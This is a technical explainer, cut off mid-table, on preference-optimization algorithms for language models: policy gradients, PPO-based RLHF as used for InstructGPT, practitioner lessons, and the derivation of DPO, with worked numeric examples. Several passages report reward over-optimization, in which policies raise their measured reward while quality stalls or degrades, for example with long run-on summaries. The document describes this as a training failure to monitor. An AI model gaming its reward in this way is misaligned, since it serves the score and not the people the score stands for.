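# Preference-optimization algorithms for language models, from PPO to GRPO

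## What do these algorithms do to a language model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a model from the same family, answers in two sentences and stops.

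Everything that happens between those two models is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers token by token. This requires someone to produce the good answers first, and it doesn't show the model what to avoid. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then use existing answers, both good and bad, to change the model's parameters so that better answers become more probable and worse ones less probable.

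### The policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, which defines a probability distribution over completions, the texts it might produce in response to a prompt. The model samples a completion one token at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole completion, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for prompt $x$, completion $y$ and parameters $\theta$. An action can be either a single token or the whole completion. Wolfe, in an overview of reinforcement learning for language models, finds that both definitions are used and that PPO usually treats each token as an action.

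Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6?". A real policy spreads its probability over an astronomical number of completions, but suppose that this one can produce only four:

| | Completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | "102" | 0.4 |
| B | "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102" | 0.1 |
| C | "112" | 0.3 |
| D | "96" | 0.2 |

The policy is right half the time. Training should move probability from C and D to A and B, and perhaps also from A to B if users like to see the working.

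### Preference pairs and the reward model

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not the quality of a condolence letter, so the first generation of these methods relied on human judgment. They used comparisons in particular, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves. A preference pair consists of two completions to one prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The labels may come from a person or, often now, from another language model.

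OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for the field. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine completions per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking can be split into pairs of completions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the ranking of a single pair is fairly weak evidence about quality.

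A reward model turns many such pairs into a score for any completion, including ones that nobody has compared. It is normally a language model whose output layer has made way for a small one that yields a single number. To train it one needs a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every completion has a hidden positive strength and that a completion wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$ and divides through by the winner's, only the difference between the scores $r$ is left:

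$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset. If annotators chose B over A, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores B one point above A and 1.31 when it scores B one point below, and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

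Only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 100 to the score of every completion to a given prompt leaves those preferences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. DPO's derivation also depends on the fact that shifting all of a prompt's scores equally doesn't change the preferences.

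The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation, and Lambert recommends it only as that. It gives each completion a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If half the annotators want brevity and the other half want the working shown, it can only average their preferences. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had not been trained on. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, but it also means that the next stage optimizes for a reward that is wrong on many individual comparisons.

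### The shared objective

With a reward $r$ in hand, one might simply look for the policy with the highest average reward. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds a second term:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over completions drawn from the current policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a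 larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves away from such text soon gets meaningless scores. Second, without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring completion, which is rarely desirable in a writing assistant. InstructGPT used the penalty for the first reason, to limit reward over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to track stalls or falls.

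PPO-based RLHF and DPO optimize this same objective in very different ways. Training with program-checked answers often omits the objective's KL penalty, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero. According to Lambert, many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models do this.

### The policy gradient

Ordinary neural-network training follows the slope of the objective with respect to the parameters. That fails here at one point. The reward arrives only after the policy has drawn definite tokens, and one cannot differentiate through a draw. The policy gradient gets round the obstacle. Leaving the KL term aside,

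$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The algorithm samples a completion and compares its reward $r$ with the baseline $b(x)$, the expected reward for the prompt. It then shifts the parameters in proportion to the difference $r-b$, called the advantage. The shift makes the completion more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

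Expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$ over all completions, so its gradient is the sum of $r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, that sum is the average of $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over completions drawn from the policy, which can be estimated by sampling. PPO starts from a token-by-token version of this estimator, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes as the most common one. Lan's *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* uses the theorem behind the estimator to relate a series of later algorithms to one another.

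So far the baseline has come from nowhere. Subtracting it is legitimate because its contribution averages out to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument only requires that $b$ not depend on the choice whose gradient it multiplies, so $b$ may depend on the prompt or on the tokens so far.

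Suppose each of the four completions to the multiplication prompt has its own adjustable number, a logit, and that the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Since A has probability 0.4, the slope of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to A's logit is $1-0.4=0.6$ if the policy drew A, and $-0.4$ if it drew anything else. A verifier, a program that checks the final number, gives a reward of 1 for 102 and 0 for anything else, so the expected reward is 0.5.

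| Completion drawn | Chance | Reward | Push on A's logit, no baseline | Push on A's logit, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Average | | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Adding a baseline cannot change the average update to A's logit, but here it reduces the variance from 0.12 to 0.02. Without a baseline, half of all draws change nothing, and the other half pull A's logit strongly in opposite directions. With a baseline, wrong answers also contribute to the update.

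With a step size of 1, the average update over many draws changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.20, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.10. Their probabilities become 0.473, 0.102, 0.250 and 0.175, so the policy is right 57.5% of the time instead of 50%. If the starting policy is also the reference model, the KL divergence after the step is about 0.012. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is about 0.001, while the expected reward rises by 0.075.

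Two features of this small calculation also appear at full scale. First, A and B earned the same reward, but A's probability rose far more because the policy already produced A more often. Second, a real update uses few samples. If the policy had sampled only A, A would have risen to 0.503 while B, an equally correct answer, would have fallen to 0.089. Unlike the completions in this example, a real model's completions share parameters, so an update on one multiplication problem also changes the answers to others. Training would be pointless without this sharing, but it also means a bad update can do damage well beyond the prompt that caused it.

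The reinforcement-learning algorithms in this family differ largely in how they compute the baseline and keep updates small. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second trained network that predicts the reward still to come, and clips updates that would change a token's probability too much. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of several completions to the same prompt.

### On-policy and offline

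The expectation in the policy gradient is over completions from the current policy, so on-policy training samples fresh completions (rollouts), scores them, updates the policy, and samples again. Offline training uses a fixed dataset assembled beforehand, possibly using quite different models. DPO in its original form is offline.

Suppose that halfway through training the policy starts to make a new mistake and answers "1002". An on-policy method will soon sample that completion, give it a reward of 0 and make it less likely. A fixed set of preference pairs collected before the mistake arose probably does not contain it, in which case no update addresses it directly. But on-policy training requires the policy to generate text throughout, which is slow, and it needs several networks at once. Lambert counts up to four for PPO: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic.

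The boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is blurred in practice. PPO takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts, so by the last step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. It corrects for this with the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The mismatch can get much worse when rollouts are long. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the policy changes several times during a single rollout.

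### A short chronology

- 2017: Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI publish PPO. They test it on simulated robots and Atari games, not on language.
- 2022: InstructGPT combines supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO into the three-step recipe for RLHF.
- May 2023: Rafailov and colleagues publish DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.
- February 2024: The Chinese company DeepSeek introduces GRPO, which drops the critic.
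- November 2024: The Tülu 3 project gives reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name, RLVR.
- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, makes RLVR famous.
- June 2026: The Chinese laboratory Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, an open-weights model whose training uses a critic again.

The last entry is surprising. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that the weights came out on 16 June, when this was a leading open model. Earlier GLM models had used GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news report on the release, attributes the change to the length of the tasks: the team had split individual attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average, so it switched to a method that judges each attempt separately.

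"Preference optimization" is an awkward name for the later part of this history. In the multiplication example, the verifier gives A and B the same reward, although many people would prefer B, and the calculation uses no preferences. Lambert therefore lists preference fine-tuning and RLVR as separate methods. They still belong in one history because the optimizer and the source of the reward are separate choices, and PPO and GRPO can each use a reward from either a reward model or a program.

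### What practitioners had to know

When a team switches algorithms, only part of its experience still applies. Some of what it has learned concerns the settings of one algorithm, such as the value of $\beta$ or the learning rate. These settings can decide whether a method works at all. DPO produced no influential models for months after its publication, until developers tried lower learning rates. The team has also learned engineering, such as how to keep expensive processors busy while the slowest rollouts finish. A third kind of knowledge is how to choose data and rewards, including which prompts to train on, who or what judges the answers, and exactly what is rewarded. Lambert considers data often far more important than the algorithm, which would make this knowledge the most valuable. Finally, the team has learned to recognize failure, especially when a rising reward curve no longer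 means a better model.

When the standard algorithm changes, knowledge about one of its components becomes obsolete if that component disappears for good, and carries over if the new method has the same requirement. Practitioners may also set the knowledge aside and need it again later, as happened with critics at Z.ai. At the time of a switch, they can't tell whether knowledge they no longer use is obsolete or will be needed again. A team that had just adopted GRPO in 2024 could reasonably have thrown away its notes on training critics, and it would have had little use for them for two years.

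## How did RLHF with PPO work, and what did its users have to know?

OpenAI brought PPO to language models through a series of projects. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), trained models to continue text in a given style and to summarize. Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied much the same method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3.

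### One training step

A PPO run repeats one cycle, several hundred times in InstructGPT's case:

1. The policy produces a completion for each of 512 prompts, and the training code records the probability of every token drawn.
2. The reward model reads each finished completion and gives it a single score.
3. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The code turns the gap between the two sets of probabilities into a KL penalty for each token.
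4. The critic predicts the reward still to come at every token. Comparing these predictions with what followed gives each token an advantage.
5. The optimizer takes eight gradient steps on the policy, each using 64 of the completions. It also trains the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that actually followed.

The code then discards the completions, and the updated policy generates new ones. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 completions over 500 cycles. There were about 31,000 prompts, so each came up roughly eight times. This stage needs prompts but no human labels.

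The reward model's score counts at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token:

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the completion, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. A token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model then lowers the reward by only 0.014, but 200 such tokens lower it by 2.8 points, almost the three-point lead that gives a completion a 95% chance of winning a comparison. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model raises the reward slightly, so the penalty is positive only on average.

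### Four models in memory

The two models in training take far more memory than the two frozen ones. Ouyang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer and kept a 32-bit master copy of the 16-bit weights. In such a setup, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight.

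| Model | Trained? | Task in each cycle | Memory at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Produces completions, then takes gradient steps | 112 GB |
| Critic | Yes | Predicts the remaining reward at every token, then takes gradient steps | 112 GB |
| Reward model | No | Scores each finished completion | 14 GB |
| Reference model | No | Supplies token probabilities for the KL penalty | 14 GB |

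That makes 252 GB, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran models of this size on machines with eight 80 GB processors each, and still needed memory-saving techniques. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, moved the two frozen models into ordinary computer memory for their largest runs. Generating completions also takes much of the training time, because the policy produces them one token at a time, whereas the other three models can process a finished text in a single pass.

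The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size as the reward model. A critic as large as the policy would have needed about 2.8 TB of memory instead of 96 GB. They found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable, which made those models poor starting points for a critic. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

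### The clipped objective

To reuse a batch for several gradient steps, PPO multiplies each token's advantage $A_t$ by the probability ratio $\rho_t$. It also limits how much the objective can gain from a change in that ratio:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

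The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ alone and replaces any other ratio with the nearer limit. At the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$ there are six cases:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

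Suppose that earlier steps on a batch have made a token 1.5 times as probable as when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is +1, the two terms in the minimum are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the token gets no gradient. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which depends on the ratio, so the gradient lowers the token's probability.

Keeping the unclipped term in the objective lets PPO correct accidental changes. A token with a negative advantage can become more probable because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. If the objective used the clipped term alone, it would be flat once the token's ratio rose above the clipping range, and nothing would reverse the mistake. When a token with a positive advantage overshoots the range, clipping stops the objective from rewarding a further increase but doesn't pull the ratio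 back. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. With clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$, it was 0.82. The best version that replaced the clip with a KL penalty on the distance between successive policies averaged 0.74.

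These results do not transfer neatly to language. Zheng and colleagues varied the clipping range on a dialogue model and found that it had little effect and that clipping, unlike the KL penalty, did not stabilize training. This is probably because clipping restrains the policy only within each cycle, so a policy that moves slightly in the same direction in each of 500 cycles can still end up far from where it began. The KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from a fixed reference model.

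### Generalized advantage estimation

The objective needs an advantage for every token, but the reward model gives only one score per completion. PPO uses the critic to spread that score over the tokens. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction of the remaining reward just before token $t$. If the prediction falls sharply once the policy has added the token, the token probably did harm. The change, including any reward received at that token, is

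$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is zero after the last token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds the later changes with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also contains a factor $\gamma$ that discounts later rewards. Language-model training usually sets it to 1, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

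At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the immediate change in the critic's prediction. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus $V_t$. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise that comes from outcomes varying a great deal between completions, but it makes the estimates more affected by the critic's errors.

Take a wrong answer to "What is 17 × 6?" and, for simplicity, treat it as three steps, with a final reward of 0 and no KL penalty. The critic here is a good one:

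| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 × 6 is 60" | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| "and 7 × 6 is 48" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| "so 108" | 0.1 | finished, reward 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda=0$, the correct first step gets a positive advantage and the error gets most of the negative advantage. With $\lambda=1$, the first step's advantage is nearly as negative as the second's. Averaging this out would take many more completions, some of them continuing correctly from the same first step. Now suppose the critic is useless and predicts 0.5 throughout. With $\lambda=0$, "so 108" gets the whole −0.5 even though it adds 60 and 48 correctly, and the real error gets an advantage of zero. With $\lambda=1$, every step gets −0.5, which is crude but at least penalizes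 the error.

Huang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, and Zheng and colleagues used 0.9. Over three steps, 0.95 is nearly the same as 1, but the weights shrink quickly over a real completion. With $\lambda=0.95$, a change in the critic's prediction 50 tokens later counts at 8% of its size, and one 100 tokens later at 0.6%. The final score still has some direct influence on the first words of a 50-token summary, but it influences the first words of a thousand-token answer almost entirely through the critic, so the critic's quality matters more as completions get longer.

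### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all starting from GPT-3. They used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for PPO. Most of the reward-model and PPO prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Few customers were typing instructions at the start, so the labelers wrote the first prompts.

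OpenAI hired its labelers through the contractor platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. It measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking completions, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the model as aligned to the preferences of these labelers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, rather than to human values in general.

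The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also included examples of good behavior. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks that should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but not otherwise. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

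Some of the gains in these comparisons with GPT-3 come from supervised fine-tuning, not PPO. A better measure of PPO's effect is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone, where 50% would be a tie. PPO also took much less compute than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3.

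PPO also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by adding next-token prediction on pretraining text to each PPO update. Raising $\beta$ to keep the policy closer to the reference model worked less well because it reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests.

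### What practitioners learned

Published equations left out much of what a working PPO run needed, and outside groups struggled to reproduce OpenAI's results. Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, compared ways of implementing each part of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model and combined the best ones into a version called PPO-max. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization project with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, repeating each run with four random seeds. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated their best model's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

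The two studies offer different evidence. Zheng and colleagues tested many alternatives, but mostly by comparing training curves from short runs on part of their data. Huang and colleagues documented over 20 details of a complete recipe that works, but among the PPO details they ran an on-and-off comparison only for reward whitening. Between them and Ouyang and colleagues, practitioners had roughly the following advice by 2024:

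1. Start the critic from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did so, as did Huang and colleagues. But a reward model learns to score only finished text. In one example from Huang and colleagues, its output was between about −4.5 and −7 for the first few tokens of a summary and 0.65 at the end, so its values for unfinished text make poor predictions at first. Zheng and colleagues found that a critic started from the supervised model ended up about equally good. Training the critic for a while before the first policy update helped more, because it made the early advantages more accurate.

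2. Whiten the rewards and advantages. Whitening divides a batch of numbers by its standard deviation, usually after subtracting the mean, so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. For rewards, Huang and colleagues kept the mean. In their comparison, reward whitening made summaries shorter and less popular with the judge, but at equal length there was no clear difference. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalizing and clipping the rewards, and advise against piling similar treatments of advantages and critic values on top.

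3. Set the KL coefficient with care, or adapt it during training. Schulman and colleagues give a simple rule for a KL penalty between successive policies: double the coefficient when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halve it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. Applied to the distance from the reference model, such a rule lets a team choose how far the policy may drift instead of guessing $\beta$. Huang and colleagues used a fixed 0.05. Zheng and colleagues also used 0.05 and found the penalty critical to stability, whereas they report that Anthropic had seen no significant effect at 0.001. The difference may simply reflect the fifty-fold gap between the coefficients. A value of $\beta$ also means little without the scale of the rewards it counteracts.

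4. Make sure that completions end properly. The reward model in the summarization project learned to give a score only at the end-of-text token, so the score of a completion without one is undefined. Huang and colleagues gave such completions a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages rambling. The value makes sense only if the scores have a suitable zero point, since a finished summary that scores −3 would otherwise do worse than one that never stops. They also warn against using the end-of-text token as padding. Training code usually ignores padding, so during supervised fine-tuning the model would never learn to stop.

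5. Watch the KL divergence and the length of completions as well as the reward. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss looked healthy while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The warning signs were a growing KL divergence, longer completions and lower perplexity, which means that the policy had become more certain of each token. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest models reached divergences of about 50 and 85. At their $\beta$ these cost 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet both runs earned a higher total reward than the others. The judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and some consisted of long strings of words without spaces.

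6. Do supervised fine-tuning first. When Zheng and colleagues applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, its command of language deteriorated severely.

7. Switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token a different probability each time. The ratios are then no longer 1 at the first step, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

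8. Mix in pretraining text if general knowledge matters. Zheng and colleagues saw PPO lower their model's score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and OpenAI's remedy reduced the loss.

The advice on monitoring has the strongest support because both groups saw the same failure with different models and tasks. Longer completions are an imperfect warning sign because they can also be better. Huang and colleagues' PPO models wrote longer summaries than their supervised models, and the judge's preference for the PPO summaries grew with length. But the judge still preferred the PPO summaries at every length when the summaries compared were of similar relative length.

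Users also could not choose a reward model by accuracy alone. Zheng and colleagues' reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version. Some errors were systematic. On the Chinese test pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from human preferences, it gave higher scores to longer answers, often with invented facts.

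Zheng and colleagues found that several well-known techniques mattered little. Runs with different limits on the overall size of the gradient were hard to tell apart, and dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not prevent collapse. They advise against an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. It stabilized training only with a carefully tuned threshold, and changing that threshold by 10% made their runs fail.

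## How does DPO do without a reward model and without sampling?

RLHF trains a reward model on human choices, then uses it to train the policy over hundreds of cycles of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy on those choices directly. The KL-regularized objective that PPO optimizes has an exact solution, which links every reward function to the policy that is optimal for it. The reward can therefore be written in terms of that policy. Substituting this expression into the loss for training a reward model gives a loss that trains the policy itself.

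### The derivation

For a single prompt, let $J(\pi)$ stand for the KL-regularized objective, which averages $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's completions.

Now define a new policy $\pi^*$. It multiplies each completion's reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

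Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big)$$

Putting this into $J$ makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

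In the multiplication example, the verifier gave the two correct completions a reward of 1 and the others 0. At $\beta=1$ the total $Z$ is 1.859, and the optimal policy is right 73% of the time instead of 50%:

| | Reference probability | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimal probability | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.585 | +0.38 |
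| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.146 | +0.38 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.62 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 | −0.62 |

At $\beta=0.1$ it would be right 99.995% of the time. A stays four times as probable as B at any $\beta$, because they have the same reward.

One cannot build a language model from this formula directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ completions of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them. But the last column of the table shows a way out. Each log-ratio is the reward minus 0.62, which is $\log Z$, so the difference between any two log-ratios is exactly the difference between the two rewards. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. Both completions in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

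$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen completion and $y_l$ the rejected one. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but this is now an ordinary model of choices with an unknown in it, and one can fit it to data. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible:

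$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, and exactly one of the shifted versions of any reward has the form of $\hat r_\theta$ for some policy. The proof requires the reference model to give every completion a probability above zero.

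DPO also needs no critic, because the term a critic would estimate, $\beta\log Z(x)$, cancels out of its loss. This term equals $J(\pi^*)$, the highest value that the objective can reach for the prompt, and it acts much like a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning without such a term has noisy gradients, and that training a second network to estimate it is also difficult.

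### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected completion is preferred, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more.

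Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, that the chosen completion has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and that the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin between them is 0.3. The second row below shows this pair:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
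| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
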